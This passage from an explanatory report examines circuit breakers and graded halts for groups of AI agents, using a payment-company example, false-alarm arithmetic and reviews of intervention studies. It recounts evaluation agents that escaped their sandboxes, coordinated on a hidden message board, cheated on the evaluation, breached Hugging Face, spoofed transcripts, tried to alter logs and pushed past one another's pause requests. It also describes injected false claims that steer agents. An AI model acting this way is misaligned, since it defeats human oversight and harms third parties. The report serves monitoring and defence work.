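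OpenAI already had a rule meant to prevent such delays. In August it announced that its most serious alerts would page the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was of this kind, the pause came about two hours late. The rule rightly makes halting the default, but it still relies on people to act when the time is up. A timer could send the stop order automatically instead.

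The harm that a group can do in the meantime depends on its size and speed. Take 700 agents that each make one call to a tool every ten seconds, or 70 calls a second between them:

| Delay | Calls made in that time |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds, Control Room's stated maximum | 2,450 |
| 12 minutes, the September detection time | 50,400 |
| 30 minutes, the time allowed for ruling out a false alert | 126,000 |
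| 2.5 hours, the September delay after the alert | 630,000 |

The payment company's agents are far slower. At 200 payments in an eight-hour day, they send one every 144 seconds, so no more than one payment would usually go out during a 35-second delay, and about 62 would go out in two and a half hours. But if the company sent the whole day's payments in one batch at five o'clock, even a 35-second delay could be too long.

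### What the July incident showed

Detection took much longer in July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations run by OpenAI. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But the agents found a way to communicate, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, the AI company whose breach preceded the House kill-switch bill.

Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July and within four hours developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. noze's *The METR investigation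 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Reviewing one agent at a time can miss the scale of coordination among agents. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents looked for credentials, others looked for security flaws, and others coordinated the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that sharing discoveries let them combine the computing power of separate evaluations and achieve far more than any of them might have alone. A single agent leaving a note for others could be a curiosity, and somebody had to compare the agents' records to see that hundreds were doing it.

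Still, the incident was not a fair test of monitoring agents individually. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not active in these evaluations, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. The agents also wrote openly about being a "swarm", so a monitor that read even one agent's reasoning might have raised the alarm.

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem earlier. One team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents caused an outage in the service that hosted the board, but the leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand what it meant. Their repairs accidentally erased the board, the evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another. The alert that led to the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. Unusual account activity triggered the alert,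 and the number of agents involved played no part.

A monitor for the whole group could count how many agents write to the same place, use the same credentials or change course soon after reading the same message. It could also watch more closely the tasks on which agents are stuck, and chart any unusual amount of contact among those agents. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that none of its models had ever solved, although those 198 made up only 22% of the evaluation.

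The monitor also needs records that the agents cannot alter. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

The agents' messages show why a stop order should not depend on their cooperation. When one agent asked the others to hold while it prepared a step, some waited. Another agent complained that its requests to pause had been ignored. A third recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused, but a different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This pressure resembles that on the five agents that first rejected the forged email. OpenAI now tests whether its models carry out unauthorized requests from other agents, according to its *How we measure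 alignment*.

Stopping everything took ten days from the alert. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation runs on 19 July. The next day, responders closed six computing environments and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, shut 311 storage areas that served as the message board, and at first blocked all outgoing network traffic from the affected research system. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job that used the main model or its close relatives, but on 29 July it found another version still running with little traffic. Responders missed that version because they had stopped only the jobs they knew about, and they would have missed the 22 accounts if they had cancelled only the credentials that OpenAI had issued. Control Room's register of jobs should make such gaps rarer, provided no engine runs outside it.

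OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, and nobody independent has published a check of the result.

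The new system first scans the model's internal activity with detectors that use little compute. A model reviews what they flag, and an automated investigator can then read the agent's full history. For sensitive work, a further check compares the agent's transcript with network records. Because the detectors may miss unfamiliar problems, the system also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for review. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

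### Slow, hold, isolate or stop all

The payment company could use four responses of increasing severity:

| Response | What it does | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Limits the agents to a few payments an hour | A control chart has just passed its limit, but no payment looks wrong |
| Hold | Keeps particular payments in the queue | Five agents have switched their votes on one invoice |
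| Isolate | Cuts some agents off from tools and from the other agents | One agent has been reading planted instructions |
| Stop all | Refuses every payment and all model output | The monitor has failed, or nobody knows how far the problem has spread |

Slowing the agents gives people more time to decide what to do. If each of the 700 agents could make only one call a minute, they would make about 408 calls in 35 seconds instead of 2,450. Slowing them is a poor response to a single dangerous action, because a forger needs only one payment to go through.

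Isolating agents makes it harder to approve a payment, which needs six approvals from the company's eight agents. If the company isolates two agents, the other six must all approve. If it isolates three, no payment can go out, and the partial halt becomes a complete one. Requiring approval from three quarters of the remaining agents instead would be dangerous. An invoice with five approvals and three rejections fails under the normal rule, but it would pass unanimously if someone got the three objectors isolated.

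OpenAI has used both narrow and broad halts. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks, then restored it in a limited form with a new monitor. The monitor can pause a single session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alert was false. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume. A narrow halt works when the problem clearly lies within one session. In July, agents in supposedly separate sandboxes had been working together, so it was safer to stop broadly and release jobs one at a time.

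The safe state can also last after work resumes. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reports that after the pause that followed the September incident, OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this isolation as normal for training its most advanced models, but adds that sandboxes alone are not enough to contain them.

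### Work that is half done or already done

A halt can interrupt an agent between two steps. Suppose the bank has sent a transfer, but the halt arrives before the software marks the invoice as paid. After the restart, the agents see an unpaid invoice and pay it again, much as Knight Capital's software kept repeating its orders. The company can prevent this by recording each step before carrying it out and giving each payment a unique reference. The bank can then reject a second transfer with the same reference.

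Undoing a completed action is harder, and how hard depends on the action. The company can delete a payment that is still in its own queue. If the money has reached a genuine supplier by mistake, the supplier can return it or deduct it from the next bill. If the money went to a forger, the company can recover it only if the receiving bank cooperates and the money is still in the account. Hugging Face could replace the credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, but nobody can undo the reading of private data.

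Payments should therefore wait in the queue for longer than the company needs to detect a problem, decide what to do and cut off the agents. At the September response times, the company would need about 2 hours and 42 minutes. A one-hour wait would have been too short, but sending each day's approved payments the next morning would have left enough time. The wait is useful only if the monitor keeps checking during it.

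### Practising the stop

The company can measure its response time by turning its proof tests into timed drills. Staff would give the agents and their sub-agents a normal load of dummy invoices, then create a false consensus without warning the people on duty. They would record when the agents agreed, when the alert came, when somebody gave the order to halt and when the last action took place. Timing the drill only from the order would miss any delay before it, like the one in OpenAI's September incident.

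Afterwards, staff should count the model calls, tool calls and dummy transfers made after the order, and compare the programs still running with the company's list of agents. Any running program missing from the list would also escape a real stop. Staff should also switch off the service that grants permissions, to confirm that payments stop when it fails. This test causes a complete halt, so it is better to run it on a quiet evening than on the last day of the month.

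OpenAI runs related exercises in which teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These exercises test whether containment holds, whereas a stop drill assumes it has failed. The drill should include an agent that keeps retrying after its requests are refused.

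## What do false halts cost, and how can they be reduced?

A breaker that can stop all payments within seconds can also stop sound ones by mistake. How often its halts are wrong depends on both the breaker's accuracy and how rare bad payments are.

### Why most halts are false

Suppose that 1% of the company's 200 daily payments are bad, and that the breaker catches 80% of bad payments and wrongly stops 5% of good ones. On an average day, with two bad payments and 198 good ones, it makes

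0.80 × 2 = 1.6 correct halts

0.05 × 198 = 9.9 false halts

Only about one halt in seven is correct, and catching every bad payment would raise that only to one in six. For half the halts to be correct, the breaker would have to wrongly stop no more than 0.8% of good payments.

As bad payments become rarer, a smaller share of halts is correct. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, the same breaker makes a correct halt about every six days and still makes ten false ones a day, so about one halt in 63 is correct. If the company reduced bad payments by improving its checks on new suppliers, the breaker would seem to get worse even though it had not changed.

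### When a halt is worth its cost

A breaker that is wrong six times out of seven can still be worth having if missed halts cost much more than false ones. Let p be the chance that a payment is bad, given what the monitor has measured. Let F be the cost of a false halt and M the cost of a missed one. Halting costs (1 − p)F on average, and letting the payment through costs pM. Halting is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

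p > F / (F + M)

Lin and colleagues trace thresholds of this kind to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should decline to answer. (The restart decision used F/M instead, because another day on hold costs the same whether or not the fault is still there.)

Suppose a false halt costs $50 in staff time and delay (F), and a missed one costs $1,000 (M). M is then 20 times F, so the limit is 1/21, or 4.8%. A halted payment in the example has a 14% chance of being bad on average, which is above the limit, so halting is worthwhile. With the breaker, false halts cost $495 a day and missed ones $400, a total of $895. Without it, the company would lose $2,000 a day, and halting every payment would cost $9,900 a day. But if only one payment in 1,000 were bad, a halted payment would have a 1.6% chance of being bad, and this breaker would cost more than it saved.

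The rule assumes that a halt always prevents the loss. If the clerk who reviews halted payments spots only a share r of the bad ones, the limit rises to F/(F + rM), which is 9.1% at r = 0.5. In the original example, the company would be better off without the breaker if the clerk spotted fewer than 31% of the bad payments the breaker halted.

### The same risk can call for different responses

Suppose a company receives two invoices for $10,000, each with a 10% chance of being forged. The company already has a phone number for the first supplier, so a call will show whether that invoice is real. The second invoice comes from a new supplier whose only contact details are on the invoice, so if it is forged, the clerk would phone the forger and then release the payment. Halting the first invoice saves $1,000 on average, while halting the second saves nothing and causes the same delay.

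What matters is the *intervention advantage*, the expected improvement from intervening:

advantage = expected outcome if someone intervenes now − expected outcome if the agents continue

A threshold on risk gives the right decisions only if this advantage rises with risk. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested the difference by replaying agents' runs up to a certain point and trying different actions from there. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a predictor trained to predict failure led to decisions with a regret (the value lost compared with the best available action) of 0.51. Training the same kind of predictor to predict the benefit of intervening reduced regret to 0.09. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems.

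Even an accurate predictor of failure can make results worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model that predicted agent failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On 100 questions that required combining facts from several articles, agents running on MiniMax-M2.1 got 64% right without these interventions and less than 39% with them. Agents running on GLM-4.7 lost between zero and four percentage points.

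The researchers explain this with a rule much like the one for costs. If interventions rescue a share r of failing runs and ruin a share d of successful ones, they help only when the failure rate exceeds d/(r + d). On ALFWorld, where the agents failed at more than 80% of tasks, most versions of the intervention helped slightly.

Holding a payment should do less damage than these interventions, since the payment can go out unchanged after a check. But if the company responded to each halt by warning the agents and asking them to vote again, the agents might abandon a correct decision.

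A company can also limit how often it disturbs sound work. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of help at every step but the last of 1,864 agent runs, and ran the resulting continuations, about 82,000 in all, to the end. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, each kind of help made successful runs worse on average when given at a random step.

Their monitor therefore caps false triggers. It estimates the benefit of helping at each step, and its threshold aims to disturb no more than a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%. The monitor improved on leaving the agents alone in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. Removing the cap reduced the gain in nine of them. The cap is based on past runs and isn't guaranteed to hold for new ones. The payment company could similarly decide how many false halts its clerk can handle and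 set the threshold to match.

### What repeated false alarms do to people

In *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that those who had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action took longer to reach the bedside. According to The Hospitalist, the 210 hours of video covered about 5,000 alarms. Action was needed for 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on the ordinary ward. Bonafide and his colleagues call the work exploratory because the sample was too small to separate the effects of several factors. For example, busy periods might produce both more alarms and slower responses.

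A larger study at a children's hospital recorded 11,745 alarms over 551 hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Only 50 required action, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Yet the slow responses endangered none of the 100 children. Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered. A payment clerk may find that harder to predict, because forgers try to make fake invoices look genuine.

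Staff may also silence alarms or switch them off. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that, before training, intensive-care nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or deactivated 61% of alarms without investigating the cause. After training, the figure was 53%. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a survey in Makkah, found that nurses in units with frequent false alarms often disabled the alarms.

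After the offshore oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, its chief electronics technician testified that managers had stopped the general alarm from sounding automatically because they did not want false alarms to wake the crew.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that the exact relationship between the number of alarms and fatigue is still unknown, and that manufacturers deliberately set monitors to give many false alarms. This makes sense if each false alarm does little harm compared with a missed emergency. But the same nurses have to attend to all the alarms, so each false one may slow their next response. In the payment example, more false halts could lower r, the share of bad payments that the clerk spots, and so raise the cost of every later halt.

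### When stopping does the harm

Sometimes a halt itself causes damage. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button when the reactor was already unstable. As the control rods went in, their graphite sections briefly strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core, which contributed to the power surge that destroyed the reactor. In August 2015, trading halts in some securities made related ones harder to price.

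A payment breaker could make a fraud worse if it blocked all contact with the bank, because the company could not then ask the bank to recall money already sent. The safe state therefore has to leave such actions available. Staff also need to test the halt in the conditions where they would use it, such as during a recall, as well as on a quiet evening.

### Halts that someone provokes

Someone who cannot steal from the company may still be able to stop its payments by tripping the breaker on purpose. A supplier in a dispute, for example, could send invoices that look suspicious enough to cause halts. If each review takes 15 minutes, 20 extra halts would take up five hours of the clerk's day. A forger could send similar invoices as cover, hoping that a tired clerk would release the forged one along with the rest.

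Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on language models' safety checks. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can exploit false positives to block legitimate users' requests. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that planted text can occupy a safety model for so long that other agents sharing it also have to wait. An attacker who overloaded the payment monitor would cause a complete halt if the breaker were fail-safe and remove the protection if it were not.

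The company can reduce the damage by holding only the invoices of the supplier that caused the halt, and by limiting the time the clerk spends reviewing any one supplier's invoices each day. Once the limit is reached, a supplier's remaining suspicious invoices would wait until the next day, so an honest supplier with many unusual invoices would be paid late. An attacker could also get around the limit by using many supplier names.

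### A second signal

Requiring two signals before halting can reduce false halts. Suppose a second signal also catches 80% of bad payments and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If the two signals are independent among good payments and among bad ones, requiring both catches 64% of bad payments but wrongly flags only 0.25% of good ones.

If they are correlated, the chance that both flag a payment is

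P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each signal flags it and ρ is their correlation. Lin and colleagues use this formula for the chance that two steps of an agent's run both succeed. Here, it has to be applied separately to good and bad payments. The table uses the same correlation for both, along with the earlier costs of $50 and $1,000:

| The breaker halts on | Correct halts a day | False halts a day | Share of halts that are right | Daily cost |
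|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% | $895 |
| Both signals, independent | 1.28 | 0.5 | 72% | $745 |
| Both signals, correlation 0.1 | 1.31 | 1.4 | 48% | $760 |
| Both signals, correlation 0.5 | 1.44 | 5.2 | 22% | $820 |
| Either of two independent signals | 1.92 | 19.3 | 9% | $1,045 |

Requiring both signals removes 95% of the false halts if they are independent, but only about half if their correlation is 0.5. Signals that use the same log or come from similar models are likely to be correlated. For example, a genuine change of bank could set off both a count of switched votes and a test for copied wording. Checking the account holder's name with the bank would be more independent.

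Requiring a second signal leads to more missed halts. If the signals are independent, the number of bad payments that get through rises from 0.4 to 0.72 a day. If a missed halt costs more than about 29 times as much as a false one, requiring both signals is worse than using one, and halting on either is better than using one. A company could also run a quick automatic check when one signal flags a payment, and send the payment to the clerk when both do.

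### A delay before tripping

Many medical alarms stop on their own. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A short delay before each alarm sounded would have silenced most of them, but would also have delayed the response to every real emergency.

A delay would help little with the forged email, but it is more useful when information is still arriving, such as a delivery note or the last agent's vote. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's uncertainty partway through a task poorly predicted failure. Checking confidence at the end and restarting if it was low gave better results than intervening during the task, with both models and on all three sets of tasks. For payments, the check can wait until the final vote but has to happen before the money is sent.

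Delays also make control charts slower to detect a change. When unanimity rises from 60% to 80%, the chart of 50-payment blocks takes an average of 2.3 blocks to signal the change. If the company waited for two blocks in a row above the limit, the average would be more than seven blocks, and the agents would decide about 250 more payments before the alarm.

### A narrower scope

One way to reduce false halts is to limit the breaker to payments where a halt is most likely to help. Suppose nine in ten bad payments are among the company's 50 hard payments a day, which involve new suppliers or changed bank details. On the 150 routine payments, the breaker would make 0.16 correct halts and 7.5 false ones a day. A halted routine payment would have a 2.1% chance of being bad, below the 4.8% limit, so these halts are not worth making. If the breaker covered only hard payments, 37% of its halts would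 be correct and the daily cost would fall to about $680, less than with a second signal.

The routine payments would then have no breaker, and a forger who learned this could imitate repeat orders. Randomly checking some of them would help detect this.

A company can run an experiment to find out where reviews help. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) randomized whether a stronger model reviewed each action that a customer-service agent proposed. For an agent running on GPT-5 nano, reviews improved results when the agent proposed cancelling an order or changing the items in it, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. For an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing requests for information had almost no effect overall but helped with requests for account details. The study compared many kinds of action without correcting for the number of comparisons,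 so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The cost of a false halt also depends on how much it stops. If a suspicion about one invoice stopped all 200 payments, a false halt might cost 200 times as much, while a correct one would still prevent only one loss. Halting would then be worthwhile only if the suspicion was at least 91% likely to be correct.

### A hold instead of a stop

A hold keeps a payment in the queue, whereas a stop cancels it and makes the agents start again. If a false hold costs a quarter as much as a false stop, the limit falls from 4.8% to 1.2%, so the company can hold payments on weaker evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends such graded responses, from slowing an agent down to shutting it off, with thresholds that reflect how serious the anomaly is.

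*Learn then Bet* (2026), which proposes a way to limit false interventions, suggests other mild responses, such as passing the task to a more capable model or requiring the agent to try a different next step. The method's guarantees cover how often the system intervenes wrongly, but not whether the response helps.

If holds are less disruptive, the company may make more of them, and the clerk still has to review each one. If holds pile up, payments will be late and the clerk will have less time for each review.

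### A trial without the power to halt

Before connecting the breaker to the payment software, the company can let it run silently and record which payments it would have stopped. A 30-day trial would cover about 5,940 good payments and 60 bad ones. If people later identified the bad payments, the company could estimate the false-halt rate to within about half a percentage point, but the catch rate only to within about ten points.

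The cost is that bad payments still go out. At the earlier rates, the company would lose $48,000 that the breaker could have saved over the month, or about $33,000 after subtracting what false halts would have cost. The company could reduce this loss by first testing the breaker on old payments.

Vasudev and colleagues propose a much shorter trial, running agents with and without interventions on 50 tasks. On ALFWorld, they estimated that interventions rescued 12% of failing runs and ruined 56% of successful ones, so the failure rate had to exceed 82% for interventions to help. It was 89%, and the full test confirmed a small gain. The 56% estimate was based on few cases, since only about one run in ten succeeded. For the payment company, 50 payments would be far too few, because they would probably include no bad ones.

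If the breaker halts payment of a forged invoice and the clerk rejects it, the accounts show no loss. A monitor trained on those accounts could classify similar invoices as safe, so the company needs to record what the clerk found as well as whether it lost money. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes the same problem in child welfare, where recorded outcomes partly reflect earlier interventions and can misstate what the risk would have been without them.

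A silent trial also doesn't show how false halts affect the people who handle them. To measure that, the company could turn on halting for a small share of payments and mix some dummy forgeries into the clerk's queue. If the clerk started releasing the forgeries, the company would know that the breaker was making too many false halts.

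## Have such breakers been tested on AI agents?

Such breakers have been tested only in parts. A full test would let agents agree on an action, detect that their agreement was anomalous, and halt the action before it took effect. No published experiment seems to have done all three. The closest work consists of proposals, simulations and measured interventions on real language-model agents. Some of these interventions responded to false claims, poor output or predicted failure. Others, such as the one in *Unanimously Wrong*, withheld answers to test questions. OpenAI's Control Room can stop real jobs, but its monitors do not look for anomalous agreement.

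### Proposals without results

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes breakers for large agent markets that do not exist yet. The breakers could trip when there is a jump in activity or in control of resources, or when agents create new tools unusually fast. The paper sets no thresholds and reports no experiment, but it calls for prototypes, starting with narrow uses that people can control.

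None of these triggers would detect one forged invoice among 200. The paper also proposes looking for collusion, such as price-fixing among supposedly independent agents. It warns that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, so a monitor that only reads messages would miss this kind of agreement.

*AgentCity* describes a detailed design and a planned experiment, but has no results yet. The system freezes an agent when two scoring models from different companies both rate its output as unusual compared with its last 20 tasks. Scoring starts only after the agent has completed five tasks. An agent is also frozen if it makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on one task. The system saves the frozen agent's memory, and a person decides whether the agent may continue.

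A shared error can become normal under this kind of baseline. If all the payment agents had made the same mistake for 20 tasks, an agent that stopped making it might freeze.

More than three freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole mission, so a few small errors could halt it by mistake. Suppose 2% of sound outputs exceed the limit, independently of one another, and a mission produces 200 outputs in 20 minutes. The mission would average four false freezes and stop by mistake about 57% of the time.

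The planned experiment has 200 agents working on shared projects for 200 rounds. It compares four sets of rules, from none to the full system, with ten runs of each. Halfway through, the researchers add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 reliable ones and declare one finished piece of work faulty. These runs were still in progress when the paper was written. The pilot studies used five agents and only checked that the set-up was feasible.

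*AgentCity* also checks agreement among agents. Agents vote by ranking all the proposals, and the system flags pairs whose rankings are unusually similar. If a flagged group has enough votes to be critical, the system delays the proposal. This is close to a circuit breaker that trips on anomalous agreement. The designers predict that this check will catch at least 80% of colluding groups of five or more within two rounds of voting.

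The planned test of this prediction is weak. With ten runs and the strict significance level the designers chose, the system passes only if it catches the group in every run. If it caught 80% of groups, it would pass only about 11% of the time (the paper gives 55%). The calculation behind the prediction also assumes that honest agents rank proposals independently, but most of the agents will run on one model, so honest agents may rank alike too. None of the 23 main hypotheses covers how often the system flags honest agents by mistake.

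### Rules for ending a debate

Several papers test rules for stopping a discussion rather than an action. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* simulates a rule that ends a debate once the signs of consensus are strong enough. If no consensus forms, the system passes the most confident individual votes to a person. The simulation could not reproduce slow drift towards a wrong answer. According to the paper, a real system would need a judge that scores both whether the agents agree and whether the claim they agree on is defensible.

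*Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) uses "circuit breaking" to mean ending a research loop once the agents' beliefs stop changing. In its tests on 40 hypotheses, a fixed schedule of three rounds was often longer than necessary. For the breakers in this report, stable agreement can be a reason to look again rather than to finish.

*ECMR* (2026) has a trigger closer to the one that the payment company needs. It scores the risk of false consensus as

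risk = g × (1 − H) × (1 − I)

where g is how concentrated the agents' answers are, H is how varied their supporting reasons are, and I is how independent their evidence is. After the forged email, all eight agents approve (g = 1), and most rely on the same message. With H at 0.2 and I at 0.1, the risk is 0.72. If several agents had confirmed the account from separate sources, raising I to 0.8, it would be 0.16. When the risk is too high, the system keeps the debate open and can challenge the leading answer or ask for an independent check.

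This score might also flag the altered supplier record because all eight agents rely on it, whereas vote counts miss it. But the agents also share one file when they approve office chairs, so the company would need a separate baseline for routine payments to avoid constant false halts.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) measures how often debate produces false consensus. Agents disagreed at first in 1,963 cases, and after three rounds of debate they agreed unanimously on a wrong answer in 469 of these, or 24%. The paper tests a check that builds a set of plausible answers, calibrated to include the right one 95% of the time, and rejects the group's answer if the set contains more than one answer. Like a breaker, the check intervenes after the agents agree, but it withholds an answer rather than stopping an action.

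### Blocking false claims between agents

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention on groups of working agents. They built groups of three or four agents in six widely used frameworks and gave one agent in each group a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the error, and in the sixth, 89% did. Some groups included a reviewer, but that did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

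In the two frameworks where a coordinator passes work to the others, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% or 16% of agents. A company with limited computing power might therefore check the coordinator's messages first.

The researchers also derived an early warning of such spread. In their model, a small error grows if

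βρ > δ

where β is the chance that an agent relying on the error passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the network of readers feeds messages back into itself. For eight agents that all read one another, ρ is 7, so an error grows unless agents drop it at least seven times as readily as they pass it on.

In a one-way chain of approvals, however, ρ is zero and the formula never gives a warning. Yet when the researchers passed a harmless codeword down such a chain, it reached about 92% of the agents. They describe the formula as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

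They then tested deliberate attacks, inserting one false message into each run on data analysis, mathematics and science questions. A plain false claim rarely affected the final output, although it did so in 47% of runs in one setting. When the message presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it corrupted 77–100% of outputs in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth. The forged email in the payment example similarly makes a false account number appear to come from a respectable source.

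Their defence is a program that sits between the agents and splits each message into separate claims. It passes claims that follow from what it has already confirmed, and returns a message to its sender if any claim contradicts the confirmed ones. For claims it cannot settle, the fastest mode adds a warning, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all. The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack:

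| Defence | Output free of the false claim | Output free of the claim and usable | Time per safe, usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 92 seconds |
| Claim checking, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 150 seconds |
| Claim checking, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 180 seconds |
| Claim checking, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 218 seconds |
| Safety check on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 99 seconds |
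| Check on which agent acts next | 76% | 16% | 65 seconds |

The last two defences kept most outputs free of the false claim, but they usually left no usable work. Similarly, if a test of a payment breaker counted only stopped forgeries, a breaker that refused every payment would get a perfect score. The averages also hide weak results. In one framework, the fastest mode stopped only 58% of the claims presented as company policy.

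The researchers also removed parts of the defence to see which mattered. When the program could still check claims but not block them or send them back, only 3% of outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2% with no defence. Warnings alone made almost no difference here, which is good evidence for connecting a monitor to something that can enforce a stop.

The experiment does not test a breaker that responds to agreement. The program would let a unanimous mistake through if no claim contradicted what it had already confirmed, and it would confirm the altered supplier record if its knowledge base contained the same false details. Every run in the defence test included a planted claim, so the results don't show how often the program would wrongly halt ordinary work. The paper uses the term "circuit breaker" for a rule that ends repeated rewriting. After a set number of attempts,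 the program drops contradicted claims, forwards unresolved ones with a warning, and lets the work continue.

### Going back a step

*COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor that sends agents back to redo faulty steps. The monitor saves the state of the work at each step, and if it finds an error, it restarts the work from a saved state with an explanation of what went wrong. In a workflow running on Qwen3-8B, this raised the average score on four sets of tests from 69.9% to 74.4% when Llama-3.1-8B was the monitor, and to 74.2% when the monitor also ran on Qwen3-8B.

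When the agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a monitor running on the same model raised the score only from 58.1% to 58.5%, while one running on Qwen3-8B raised it to 63.6%. The larger gain may have come from Qwen3-8B being the stronger model, so the result doesn't establish that a monitor should run on a different model from the agents.

The monitor runs in parallel with the agents so that it does not delay them. On hard arithmetic, the workflow took 15.0 seconds with the Llama monitor and 15.6 seconds without a monitor. This design suits work that an agent can redo, such as a calculation. A payment could go out before the monitor finished checking it, so the company would have to hold the money until then.

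### The missing experiment

For a decisive test, researchers need to know the right outcome of each action in advance. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test environment for agents that handle construction finance, shows how to score such actions. In 278 of its cases, the agent should prepare a payment, payroll run or filing but not carry it out. The software records every call, and an agent that executes the step fails, even if the details are correct. Researchers could put groups of agents in a similar environment with a dummy bank and let the breaker decide whether each payment the group approves goes through.

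The test should include both false consensus that arises naturally and false consensus that researchers induce with forged emails and altered records. Planted errors are easier to count, but a breaker might learn to recognise the planting. Findings by Pitre and colleagues suggest what the natural cases should cover. Of the 1,913 runs in which they found premature consensus, 1,053 involved agents that agreed because others did, 571 involved an early answer that the group never abandoned, and 367 involved missing or incomplete evidence. Some runs fell into more than one category.

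Reid and colleagues describe how agents can reach a false consensus because they share a model or because they conform to one another. Researchers could separate these causes by running the same cases with eight copies of one model and with a mixed group, each with and without discussion. They should also try a monitor that uses no language model, because both causes can affect a language-model monitor too.

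Every group should face the same payments with the breaker on and off. The researchers would fix the threshold on separate cases beforehand, then report three results with equal prominence:

- *Missed halts*, as a share of all the false consensuses, with natural and induced cases counted separately.
- *False halts*, as a share of sound payments, with routine and hard payments counted separately.
- *Delay*, from the vote that authorised the payment to the moment the bank could no longer receive it, along with how long sound payments waited.

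If the breaker misses about 20% of false consensuses, researchers would need about 250 false consensuses to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. If these occur naturally in 1% of payments, that would take about 25,000 payments. The researchers could use fewer by including extra hard cases, as long as they then adjusted the results to the normal mix. Estimating a false-halt rate near 1% to within half a point would take about 1,500 sound payments of each kind. These must be different payments, because repeated runs of the same one are not independent evidence.

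### What would count against these breakers

The most important comparison is with a rule that ignores agreement. Suppose 20 of 2,000 payments are bad and the clerk has time to review 100. If the breaker's 100 halts caught 12 of the bad payments, and halting the 100 largest changes of bank details also caught 12, watching the agents' agreement would have added nothing. This could realistically happen, since Wang and colleagues found that their measures of agreement may have mainly identified hard questions.

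The case for the breaker would also be weaker if it caught planted forgeries but missed most natural errors, usually tripped after the money had gone, or caused false halts that cost more than the losses it prevented. A breaker that worked only until the next model update would be of little use to a company that could not afford to recalibrate it after each update.

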